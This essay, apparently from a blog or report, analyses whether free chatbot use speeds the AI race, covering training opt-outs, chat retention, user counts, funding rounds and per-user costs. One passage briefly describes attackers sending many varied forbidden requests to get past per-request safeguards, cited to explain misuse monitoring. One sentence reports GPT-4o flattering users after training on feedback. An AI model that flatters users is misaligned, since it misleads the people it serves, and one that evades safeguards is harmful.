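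People can't choose an opt-out they don't know about, so the share who had deliberately opted out was probably well below half. That share may have risen since, because companies have told more users about their data practices. Anthropic showed its pop-up to every existing Claude user in 2025, and TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* describes a June 2026 session that began with a warning that people review some saved chats. Still, people who know about a setting don't always change it. Many of those interviewed in 2023 wanted to opt out of ChatGPT's training, including some who weren't worried about what they had shared, but they faced the hidden form and the loss of their history.

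A default can therefore matter much more to a lab than the decisions of the few people who change it. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in five changes the training setting, whichever way it starts, and that their chats are as useful as anyone else's. The lab can then train on 80% of chats if the setting starts on, and 20% if it starts off. The table applies these shares to the two illustrative curves given earlier for the value of data from n users.

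| Default | Chats the lab can train on | Value lost if it grows as n^0.1 | Value lost if it grows as n^0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on | 80% | 2% | 11% |
| Training off | 20% | 15% | 55% |

The same number of people change the setting whether training is on or off by default, but the lab loses between five and seven times as much data when it is off. A law requiring training to be off by default would therefore reduce the data labs get much more than reminding friends to opt out would. A lab with a billion users would still have a great many chats to train on.

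### Storing chats without training on them

A company can store a chat without training a model on it. If it keeps the conversation only to look for signs of misuse and later deletes it, no model's parameters have changed. People often confuse storage with training, and a 2026 dispute over Anthropic's business terms shows why it helps to distinguish them.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30-day storage of all prompts and replies for its most capable models, then Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule overrode existing zero-retention arrangements, so a company with one could either turn storage on to use the new models or keep zero retention and stay with older ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* points out that consumers saw no change because the company was already storing their chats for safety purposes.

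Anthropic's reason was that it could not detect some attacks by examining one request at a time. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work, and each version may look harmless on its own. Anthropic said that its employees could read a conversation only if its systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing, and that it would log every time an employee did so.

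Anthropic later said, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that it had not introduced the rule in order to train on business data and would never train on such data without explicit permission. That promise and the contract behind it protect customers, because the 30-day limit alone leaves enough time to train on stored chats. Cursor, for example, retrains its model on programmers' reactions within hours.

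Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models with puzzles it keeps secret, decided not to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have stored the questions.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans it for patterns of misuse and sends any warnings to the customer's staff, so nobody at Anthropic has to read it. Anthropic planned to introduce it in stages from the autumn. In November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company still stored data for 30 days by default for its most capable models, including the new Fable 5.2, but eligible businesses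 could use zero retention while they waited for the new system.

OpenAI responded to the same problem by promising approved business customers zero retention on its most capable models. It also previewed a system that would look for misuse across many requests without letting its staff read them. According to the newsletter, the company's software must still be able to read the data in both designs, and neither company had published an independent audit.

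None of this storage gives a lab new training data, so it adds little to what critics of the race fear most. It may still help a lab indirectly. Anthropic says its safeguards let it release the abilities of Mythos 5 more widely, as Fable 5, and a lab that can release a powerful model safely can also sell it sooner.

Stored chats carry other risks for the people who wrote them, because someone may later demand or steal them. In 2025, during the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had already erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention, because the company had never kept their data. The order was meant to preserve evidence, so it gave OpenAI no new right to train on the chats.

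Human review of chats isn't always used for training, but at Google it can be. Reviewers mark Gemini's poor replies and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Turning off Keep Activity stops this for future chats, but reviewers may still read them to protect Google, its users or the public. Google disconnects chats that have already been reviewed from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user turns off the setting or deletes their history.

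OpenAI lets a few staff and contractors read chats to investigate abuse, give support, fix product problems or handle legal matters. They may also read chats to improve OpenAI's models, unless the user has opted out.

### What a lab can learn without training

Labs can also study how people use their products without training a model on the conversations. Anthropic's Clio system uses AI models to find common patterns across millions of chats. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that the research version removes private details and reports a pattern only if enough different people show it. Employees see the patterns but not the conversations.

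This kind of analysis does not depend on permission to train. When Anthropic described the system in *Clio* (2024), it did not train on consumer chats by default, but it still analysed them. The results covered individual users and excluded business customers, including all API users. Anthropic's current description of Clio doesn't limit the analysis to people who allow training. It also mentions a separate version for safety work, whose results a few staff can trace to individual accounts.

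Google has a comparable exception. Its privacy notice says that the Gemini activity settings do not control whether it turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services. Google may therefore still use a person's chats in this way after they switch off Keep Activity.

An opted-out chat could still help improve a model. If Clio found that thousands of people had to remind Claude about an allergy they had already mentioned, engineers could fix the fault with synthetic examples, and Claude would improve without training on the users' own words.

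However, one person would almost always contribute nothing to that improvement, because Clio reports only what many people have in common. Aggregate analysis weakens the claim that opting out withholds everything useful for capability, but it gives an individual little reason to think that what they still contribute matters.

### The lunch chat after an opt-out

Suppose the mother turns off training in ChatGPT, opens a new chat, and asks for the lunch plan again. She corrects the almond butter as before, but this time she doesn't rate anything. The table shows what happens to each thing she gave OpenAI in the original chat.

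| What she gives | After opting out | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Text to train on | Stops | OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations. |
| The correction about almonds | Stops as training data | It is part of the same conversation. |
| Ratings | Stop only if she never gives one | A single rating can release the whole chat for training. |
| Information for OpenAI's staff | Shrinks | They may no longer read the chat to improve models, but may still do so to investigate abuse or fix the product. |
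| Attention to advertisements | Unchanged | Ads have separate controls, which affect how OpenAI personalises them. |
| One more weekly user | Unchanged | She has still used the product. |
| The cost of answering her | Unchanged | The reply needs the same computing power. |

ChatGPT can also go on remembering her daughter's allergy, because memory has its own setting.

The results would differ somewhat at other labs. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says Claude carries no ads, so a free Claude user who opts out gives Anthropic even less. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to choose ads, but that it keeps some information, such as how often someone uses Gemini, until they delete their Google account. Opting out does not prevent that kind of measurement.

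Opting out therefore removes most of a free user's direct contribution to training, if they do it early and avoid the rating buttons. For most people that contribution was already tiny. Opting out is still sensible for anyone who objects to contributing, since in ChatGPT it takes less than a minute and they keep their chat history.

Moving to a stricter privacy tier is a worse choice for someone who wants to give labs as little as possible. Business plans and the API keep data out of training by default, but customers usually pay for them. A person who leaves a free account for one of these gives the lab money instead of a small amount of data, and the lab can spend that money on anything, including better data.

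If the mother stays on the free plan with training turned off, OpenAI can still include her when it tells investors how many people use ChatGPT each week. No privacy setting removes her from that count, so she would have to stop using ChatGPT to leave it.

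## Whether user numbers bring in investment and spur rivals

Sarah Friar's argument that wider use of ChatGPT brings in investment, which then pays for better models, depends on a chain of causes:

1. Someone uses the product, and the company's count of active users rises.
2. Investors see the higher count and expect the company to earn more later.
3. They value the company more highly, so it can raise the same sum by selling a smaller share of itself. To raise $20 billion, a company worth $500 billion after the sale gives up 4%, while one worth $1 trillion gives up 2%.
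4. The company spends the money on computing power and uses some of it to train more capable models.
5. Rivals respond by spending more or releasing their own models sooner.

Rivals might also react to the user count directly, without waiting to see what investors do.

The effect of extra users can shrink at every step. Suppose, using invented figures, that a 10% rise in users led investors to expect 5% more revenue, and that the lab could then raise 2.5% more money and buy 1.25% more computing power. Good evidence for one step is therefore weak evidence about the whole chain.

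### How companies count a user

A company's servers record an identifier, usually an account, for each visit. The number of weekly active users is the number of different identifiers recorded over seven days.

The number of accounts can differ from the number of people using them. Free plans limit how many messages a user can send, which gives people a reason to open another account. By early 2025 OpenAI had stopped requiring a phone number from new users and let people use ChatGPT's search without signing in. If a company counts browsers when people don't sign in, someone with a phone and a laptop can be counted twice. A family that shares an account is counted as one person. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how large these errors are. If one person in ten had a second account active in the same week, 1.2 billion accounts would belong to about 1.09 billion people.

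A constant share of duplicate accounts would inflate the total number of users without changing its growth rate. A rising share is a greater risk for investors, because the extra accounts look like new customers.

Companies also count users over different periods. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, and Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in the same month. These figures can't be compared directly. A billion monthly users could mean an average of anywhere from about 230 million weekly users, if each person opened the app on only one day a month, to a billion, if everyone opened it every week.

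Even an accurate user count would not distinguish likely subscribers from people who will never pay. Between September 2024 and February 2025, ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from 200 million to 400 million, but its paying subscribers rose only from about 11.5 million to 15.5 million. So the second 200 million users added roughly a third as many subscribers as the first.

### What OpenAI told investors

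When OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, it said that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. The count reached 700 million that August, according to Itdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users*, and 800 million in October. OpenAI reported 900 million with its $110 billion round in February 2026. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted that this was short of the company's earlier forecasts.

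Besides the weekly count, the February announcement included more than 50 million consumer subscribers, more than 9 million paying business users and 1.6 million weekly users of Codex, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI raises 110B locks in 5 GW of NVIDIA AI capacity*. Just over a month later, OpenAI announced a funding total of $122 billion. By then it was reporting revenue of $2 billion a month, more than 40% of it from businesses, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI closes 122B scales compute strategy across clouds and chips*.

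| Announcement | Money raised | Valuation including the new money | ChatGPT's weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | 500 million |
| February 2026 | $110 billion | $840 billion | 900 million |
| About a month later | $122 billion | $852 billion | 900 million |

The two 2026 announcements appear to describe a single round that grew, although Converge Digest treats them as separate investments. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the February investment, and adding $122 billion gives exactly the $852 billion valuation.

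Between March 2025 and spring 2026, the number of weekly users rose by 80% while OpenAI's valuation nearly tripled. If the valuation had only kept pace with users, it would have reached $540 billion, so investors were also responding to something else, such as revenue, better models or general enthusiasm for AI. User growth may not explain even the first $240 billion of the increase, because these other factors were growing too.

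The February round is harder to interpret because almost three-quarters of the money came from companies that sell what OpenAI needs. Amazon, which rents out computing power, put in $50 billion, and Nvidia, which makes chips, put in $30 billion. SoftBank also put in $30 billion. The two suppliers had a reason to invest that an ordinary shareholder would not. Some of the money also came with conditions, which reportedly included OpenAI going public or achieving artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that roughly matches human ability. A larger free audience doesn't directly meet either condition.

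OpenAI clearly thinks user numbers help it raise money, since it keeps putting them in these announcements. But companies choose their most flattering figures for press releases, so a number's prominence there does not show how much weight investors gave it.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to be more careful in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), because investors can sue if an S-1 misleads them. A company must file an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, before it sells shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic's appeared on 26 October, and an amendment a week later added third-quarter results.

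In the filing, Anthropic measures demand mainly by how much customers spend. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, including more than 1,900 that had brought in over $1 million and about 250 that had brought in over $10 million. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%. Companies usually calculate this by dividing what their customers from a year ago pay now by what those same customers paid then. By that definition, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, excluding any revenue from new customers.

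Sacra, drawing on the filing, puts Anthropic's revenue from its 11,900 large customers at $26.1 billion, or 74% of the total. The other 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers. On average, each large customer brought in roughly $2.2 million and each small one $230, so one large customer brought in about as much revenue as 9,600 small ones.

Even within a business, the number of users is a poor guide to revenue. Employees who use Claude's Enterprise plan for work other than coding bring in less than $75 each a month on average, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that usage-based sales, which depend on how much work customers give the models, made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A company's bill can therefore multiply without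 any new users, for example when an engineer runs an agent overnight.

Spending also has weaknesses as a measure of demand. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, points out that one of them switching supplier could hurt the company badly. Another 5% to 7% of revenue came from customers who were breaking Anthropic's rules. Some outside experts think much of this was distillation by competitors, in which case some of the demand that impressed investors came from rivals catching up.

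### Audiences and share prices in the dot-com boom

Investors faced a similar problem in the late 1990s, when hundreds of internet companies had large audiences and no profits. Those companies' shares traded publicly, so researchers could compare their audience sizes with their share prices.

Trueman, Wong and Zhang (2000), in *The eyeballs have it*, found no significant link between internet companies' net income and their share prices. Gross profit, considered separately, helped to explain prices, as did measures of how many people used the companies' websites. The University of Washington's *Stock study finds that for Internet firms popularity pays* (2000) describes another team's study of 86 internet companies, which found that those with the most-visited sites had higher stock values even when they were losing money.

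These studies used prices from the boom, when investors may have been paying far too much for popularity. Internet shares then lost about 45% of their value between February and May 2000. Demers and Lev (2000), in *A Rude Awakening*, examined companies that served consumers, using data from both before and after the fall. They combined many measures of web traffic into three:

- *Reach* is how many different people visit a site, usually as a share of everyone online.
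- *Stickiness* is how long visitors stay and how many pages they view.
- *Loyalty* is how often the same visitors return.

All three helped to explain share prices in both 1999 and 2000, so investors still cared about audiences after the bubble burst. Before it burst, they had also treated spending on advertising and product development as an investment that would pay off, but afterwards, on average, they no longer did. In both years, investors paid more for companies that could cover their losses for longer.

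The number of weekly active users mostly measures reach. It doesn't measure how long someone stays, and it captures loyalty only in that a person has to come back the following week to be counted again. An investor who followed Demers and Lev would want to know more than ChatGPT's weekly total, including how quickly OpenAI was using up its cash.

The dot-com studies support a link between audiences and investment, but they don't establish that one caused the other. An excellent product could attract both visitors and investors, even if the investors never looked at the site's traffic. The studies also compared companies at the same point in time. A site with twice its competitor's audience might deserve a higher price, but both prices could still collapse, as dot-com prices did in 2000. Serving another visitor usually cost those websites very little, whereas every chatbot reply uses a noticeable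 amount of computing power.

### From money to computing power

Labs spend most of the money they raise on computing power, or promise to. Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month* reports that OpenAI called computing power its strategic advantage. OpenAI's February funding round came with five gigawatts of capacity on Nvidia's systems. Companies now measure data centres in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

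OpenAI set aside only two of those five gigawatts for training. The other three were for inference, which means running trained models, mainly to answer users. Users therefore take up some of the computing power that their numbers help to pay for. A lab that doubles its free audience may raise more money and still have less computing power left for its next model, if serving the new users takes more capacity than the new money buys.

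Anthropic's accounts show a looser connection between raising money and spending it. The company raised $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about the filing (Parekh, 2026). At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of the $141.1 billion it had raised in its history, so investors' money was not yet paying for many chips.

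It may still have helped Anthropic to order them, because suppliers are more willing to sign long contracts with customers that have money in the bank. By early November Anthropic had promised to pay about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for computing. It had about $147 billion available, including unused credit, so most of the rest will have to come from future customers or investors.

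Money can't always buy computing power quickly, either. Anthropic said it had sometimes wanted more than cloud providers were willing to supply. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, which costs considerably more than capacity under its long contracts. When chips are scarce, some of a lab's extra investment goes to outbidding other labs for them. That helps the lab that pays but does less to speed up the race as a whole.

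### How Google reacted to ChatGPT

ChatGPT's first weeks provide the best evidence that free users can spur a rival. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people signed up within five days. By 21 December the New York Times had reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had reassigned teams to work on a response. The newspaper reported in January that Google planned to unveil more than 20 AI products that year and was pressing its fairness and ethics reviewers to approve products faster. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and in April it merged its two main AI research groups into Google DeepMind.

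Google was probably alarmed by the public demand for a chatbot that became clear in December, rather than by a better model. ChatGPT ran on a refined version of models that software developers had been able to use for months, and Google had built a capable chatbot of its own, LaMDA, which it had been reluctant to release widely. None of ChatGPT's users were paying at the time, since OpenAI did not start selling subscriptions until February.

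The well-known estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January cannot have caused Google's alarm, because analysts at the bank UBS published it at the start of February, more than a month after the code red. Google reacted to a much smaller audience that was growing very fast and might start asking a chatbot the questions it had been typing into Google. Microsoft's plans to build OpenAI's technology into its own search engine added to the pressure.

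This case is worrying for critics of the race, because Google seems to have moved faster and become less cautious about releasing products because millions of people tried a rival's free chatbot. But those people showed Google that the public liked chatbots, which it had not known. By late 2026 every frontier lab knew this, so labs learned much less from another million users than they had from the first million.

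### OpenAI's own code red

Three years later the roles were reversed. On 1 December 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a memo that the company was in a code red over ChatGPT, according to reports in The Information and the Wall Street Journal. He wanted them to make the chatbot faster, more reliable and more personal. To free up staff, OpenAI would delay work on advertising and on agents for shopping and health.

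When OpenAI reacted, ChatGPT had more users than Gemini, with about 800 million a week compared with the 650 million a month Google had reported. But Gemini's count had grown from 450 million in July, and in November Google had released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many standard tests. Because Gemini was gaining users and improving at the same time, we can't tell from this episode which worried Altman more.

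It is also unclear how much the code red accelerated the race. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said that the code red had helped, but that the model had been in development for a long time and its release was not timed in response. Most of the improvements Altman asked for would make ChatGPT more pleasant to use without making the next model more capable. The Wall Street Journal also reported that he wanted better use of signals from users, the kind of feedback that had helped make GPT-4o flatter people earlier that year. If that report is right, competition for users gave OpenAI a reason to rely more on their feedback.

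Labs also follow rivals whose products have small audiences. Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025, when few people outside software had heard of it. OpenAI followed with a version of Codex that ran on programmers' own computers in April and a cloud version in May. OpenAI may have been building Codex anyway, but both companies could see that programmers would pay for a tool that did their work well. By June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* was crediting Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, and warning that the lead might not last because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out.

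### Telling popularity from quality

A better model by itself attracts users, earns revenue and alarms rivals. If all three increase together, the user count may be a result of the lab's success and contribute little to it. The most useful cases for testing whether user numbers matter in themselves are those in which popularity and quality diverged.

Google reacted strongly in December 2022 when ChatGPT's popularity jumped, even though the underlying technology had changed little. This suggests that a large audience can spur rivals without a major technical advance, at least when it reveals a new market.

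Business spending seems to follow quality more closely. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and move work between them as each new release changes which model does a job best. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals' in practice, although he also mentions a claim that customers use less AI in the summer. Investors noticed the slowdown, and Parekh reports that by late October some were discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion for Anthropic, down from the $2 trillion they had discussed earlier.

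"Quality" here means how good customers find a model when they use it for work, which can differ from its test scores. Price matters too. The head of one company that buys AI said in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that some free-to-download models were as good as the expensive ones. A lab can therefore lose revenue even while its models improve and its user count grows.

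### More than a billion users and a difficult funding round

In late 2026 OpenAI had the largest audience in AI, with about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, but it was having trouble raising money. Its annualised revenue, a projection of a year's income from recent sales, was roughly $50 billion at the end of November. That was about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below what OpenAI had expected, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. The company was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after it had reduced both the sum and the valuation it was asking for.

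Forlini, relying on a Wall Street Journal report, puts at least part of the blame on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that customers had not increased their spending. OpenAI's revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters.

Anthropic went public that November, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By early December its shares were trading 45% above their initial price, which would value the company at about $2.2 trillion. But the research firm Emarketer forecast that only 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Claude also carries no advertising, so Anthropic could not have told investors that it would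 one day make money by showing ads to its free users.

Some analysts had explained the difference months earlier. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), published in June, gave Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 for business quality and OpenAI 4.8. It pointed out that 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from business customers.

OpenAI's history is a better test than the comparison with Anthropic, because it avoids some of the differences between the two companies. In early 2026, OpenAI had 900 million weekly users and raised $122 billion. That autumn, it had about 300 million more users but struggled to raise a sixth as much. If investors had mainly been paying for audience size, raising money should have become easier. The most visible change for the worse was in revenue growth, although by then investors also had a new way to invest in AI, by buying Anthropic's shares.

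OpenAI's difficulty raising money counts against Brendan Long's assumption that the big labs can raise as much as they want, even though the company reportedly still had $130 billion. But it weakens his argument mainly as it applies to paying users. If stalled revenue makes investors hesitate, a business that doubles its spending on ChatGPT makes OpenAI's next funding round a little easier. A free user who only adds to the weekly user count seems to help much less.

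Free users may still help OpenAI raise money, despite the events of late 2026. Investors might have offered far less for a ChatGPT without them, though nobody knows. Some of its 100 million subscribers began on the free plan, and advertisers pay to reach people who never subscribe. People who use ChatGPT for free at home may also ask for it at work. This route to business customers is evidently not essential, since Axios, citing data from the payments company Ramp, reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in the number of business customers in April 2026.

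Investors' doubts don't necessarily slow OpenAI down. A company whose revenue isn't growing may cut its research spending, or it may rush to release a model to win customers back. Google can pay for much of its AI work with its search profits, so it can respond to ChatGPT's user numbers without first persuading investors to value Gemini's users.

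## Whether a free user costs a lab money or earns it

OpenAI lost $20.92 billion on its operations in 2025, according to audited accounts reported in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*. Zitron is a well-known AI sceptic, but people familiar with the matter confirmed his figures to the Financial Times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). The loss comes to about $23 for each of the 900 million people who were using ChatGPT each week by early 2026. A person who quits the free plan doesn't save the company $23 a year, however, because $19.18 billion of its costs went to research and development, and OpenAI would have spent nearly all of that whether or not any particular person used its chatbot.

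### Running costs, training costs and busy chips

The marginal cost of a chat is what the lab spends to answer one more question, mostly on chips and electricity. A lab that has rented chips for a year pays for them even when they are idle, so answering a question at a quiet hour may cost it little more than the electricity.

Training a model costs the same whether a million people use it or a billion. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025, and spent about $4 billion on computing to run its models. The remaining $2 billion did not cover the roughly $5 billion it had spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. A lab can therefore make money running a model and still lose money overall.

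When every chip is busy, a free chat also has an opportunity cost, which is the value of what the chip could have done instead, such as serving a paying customer or running an experiment. OpenAI says its revenue "directly tracks available compute", which grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. This could be because OpenAI can sell all the capacity it has, or because it buys more chips as demand grows. In August 2026 it gave free users unlimited text chats, which suggests those chats weren't crowding out much paid work.

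Critics of the AI race should care most about how many chips free chats take away from research. But a lab that runs short of chips can slow or limit free chats before it cuts research.

### An estimate for ChatGPT

A rough estimate of what one regular free user costs OpenAI needs several assumptions:

1. The user asks seven questions a day, every day. This is a guess, and the average free user may ask fewer.
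2. For each question, the model reads 1,000 tokens, including some of the earlier conversation, and writes 500.
3. The model is GPT-5.6 Luna, at its July 2026 price of $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens.
4. Serving the user costs OpenAI exactly what it charges software developers for the same tokens.

Seven questions a day is 2,555 a year. These would use about 2.56 million input tokens, which cost $0.51, and about 1.28 million output tokens, which cost $1.53, for a total of $2.04 a year.

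OpenAI's advertising revenue has been changing too fast for a single figure to represent it. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year in August, $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on 30 November. Divided among 1.1 billion non-paying users, that is $0.91, $1.82 and $2.73 per user a year. The user in the estimate would lose OpenAI about 20 cents a year at the rate before the holidays and earn it about 70 cents a year at the Cyber Monday rate.

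OpenAI has since moved free users to a cheaper model. It began giving them GPT-6 Luna on 8 October, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026), although OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* names GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-6 Luna costs developers $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). At those prices, the same 2,555 questions cost $0.89.

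The table shows how the result changes with the model, the number of questions and the length of the answers.

| Model and use | Cost per year | Ads minus cost, at $2 billion a year | Ads minus cost, at $3 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, seven questions a day | $2.04 | −$0.23 | +$0.68 |
| GPT-6 Luna, seven questions a day | $0.89 | +$0.92 | +$1.83 |
| GPT-6 Luna, three questions a day | $0.38 | +$1.43 | +$2.34 |
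| GPT-6 Luna, seven questions a day with 1,300-token answers | $1.92 | −$0.10 | +$0.81 |
| GPT-6 Sol, seven questions a day | $17.89 | −$16.07 | −$15.16 |

The longer answers are realistic for some questions. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026) that Luna's average answer on a test of medical questions grew from 2,920 characters to 5,289 with the new version. English text has about four characters per token, so 5,289 characters is roughly 1,300 tokens. If everyday answers grew as much, the extra length would offset much of the saving from the lower price.

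The choice of model matters far more. GPT-6 Sol, the model subscribers get, costs developers $2 and $10 per million tokens, 20 times Luna's price. If free users had Sol, advertising would pay for only a small part of their chats. OpenAI controls the cost by giving them Luna. When it removed the limit on text chats in August, The Decoder described the change as more chats but a weaker model.

The Cyber Monday figure may be a holiday peak. If advertising fell back to its August rate, the seven-question user on GPT-6 Luna would bring in $0.91 and cost $0.89, so OpenAI would roughly break even.

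Individual users also differ widely from these averages. OpenAI shows ads only in certain countries, so a free user elsewhere brings in no advertising revenue. Where advertisers pay per click, revenue from the few users who click can cover the cost of many who don't. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, the woman's lunch chat would cost about a tenth of a cent. If the grocery service paid 50 cents for a click, one click would cover the cost of more than 500 chats like hers.

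The estimate leaves out some of the more expensive things free users can do, such as creating images, uploading files, searching the web and pressing a "Think" button that gives the model more time on a hard question. OpenAI's cost may also be lower than the price it charges developers, if it sells at a profit, or higher, if it sells at a loss to win customers.

### What OpenAI's accounts show

Company-wide figures suggest a higher cost than this estimate. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI spent over $8 billion on running its models in 2025, including about $4.5 billion to serve paying users. That leaves about $4 billion for free users, or about $6 each if an average of 650 million people a week used the free plan that year. PitchBook (2026) estimates a lower total of $2.9 billion for 910 million non-paying users, or about $3.20 each.

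Falling costs probably explain some of the gap. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, which it attributed to more efficient models and serving systems, according to TechSpot. The rest of the gap could come from images, files and other uses that the estimate leaves out.

The figures Zitron published from OpenAI's audited accounts have no separate line for free users, so they don't show whether those users cost the company money or earn it. OpenAI could have included the cost of free users in cost of revenue, which is the direct cost of providing its products, or in sales and marketing. Cost of revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025, while sales and marketing rose from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025.

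PitchBook counts the free plan as part of the direct cost. Sevilla and his co-authors think OpenAI counted it as marketing in 2025, since free access is the company's main form of advertising. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI“57亿美元销售费用”，比可口可乐还多，可能把毛利率“做高”了*, Zitron also suspects that OpenAI's marketing expense includes the cost of running models. He points out that the expense is larger than Coca-Cola's annual marketing budget.

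Sacra's estimate gives some support to that suspicion. It puts the cost of running OpenAI's models in 2025 at $8.4 billion, more than OpenAI's entire cost of revenue. If both figures are right, OpenAI must have recorded at least $900 million of the cost of running its models somewhere else. But only $527 million of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, a major supplier of its computing power, appear under sales and marketing, compared with $6.05 billion under cost of revenue. For most of the free plan's cost to be in the marketing line, OpenAI would have had to serve free users largely on other companies' chips.

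Where OpenAI records the cost of serving free users affects how profitable its paid products look. On the published figures, 43% of its revenue was left after the cost of revenue. If OpenAI recorded the $4 billion for free users as marketing, moving it to cost of revenue would reduce that share to about 12%. The move wouldn't change the company's total loss or the amount it saves when a free user quits.

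Sacra reports a projection that running all of OpenAI's models would cost $14.1 billion in 2026. If free users again accounted for 40% to 50% of that, they would cost between $5.6 billion and $7.1 billion, about twice what ads would bring in even at the Cyber Monday rate. The projection may not account for the cheaper models that OpenAI introduced later in the year. Still, ads probably didn't cover the cost of free use over 2026 as a whole, because for most of the year they brought in much less than in December. By then, a free user who only typed questions may well have brought in enough ad revenue to cover their own cost.

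### Free users who later pay

Subscriptions could be worth more to OpenAI than ads. A $20-a-month plan brings in $240 a year. At the 33% gross margin PitchBook gives for OpenAI, about $80 of that is left after running costs. A free user with a 1% chance of subscribing for a year is then worth an extra 80 cents on average.

The actual chance that a free user starts paying may be higher. ChatGPT had about 59 million paying users in February 2026, including business seats, and more than 100 million by December. If all the extra subscribers came from the free plan, about one in twenty free users started paying. At $80 per subscriber, that averages $4 per free user, more than ads bring in even at the holiday peak. If they all chose the $8 Go plan, the average would be $1.60.

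Not all of this is a benefit of free use, because some subscribers would have paid from the start if there had been no free plan. Unlimited free chats also give others less reason to upgrade. PitchBook reports that 41% of subscribers leave within a year. Heavy users can still cost the company money after they start paying. Fortune (2025) quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI was losing money on its Pro subscriptions because people used them much more than it had expected.

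OpenAI also uses data about free users to sell them subscriptions. In an email dated 30 April 2026, it told users that it shared limited data with advertising partners to promote its own products on other platforms, such as Instagram. The data includes email addresses and cookie IDs, which identify a person's browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports that WIRED found the sharing on by default for two free accounts but not for paying users. Two accounts are a small sample, but OpenAI gives the example of showing a free user an ad for Pro. It says it scrambles email addresses before sharing them and does not share conversations or uploaded files. Users can turn the sharing off under "Marketing Privacy" in ChatGPT's data controls.

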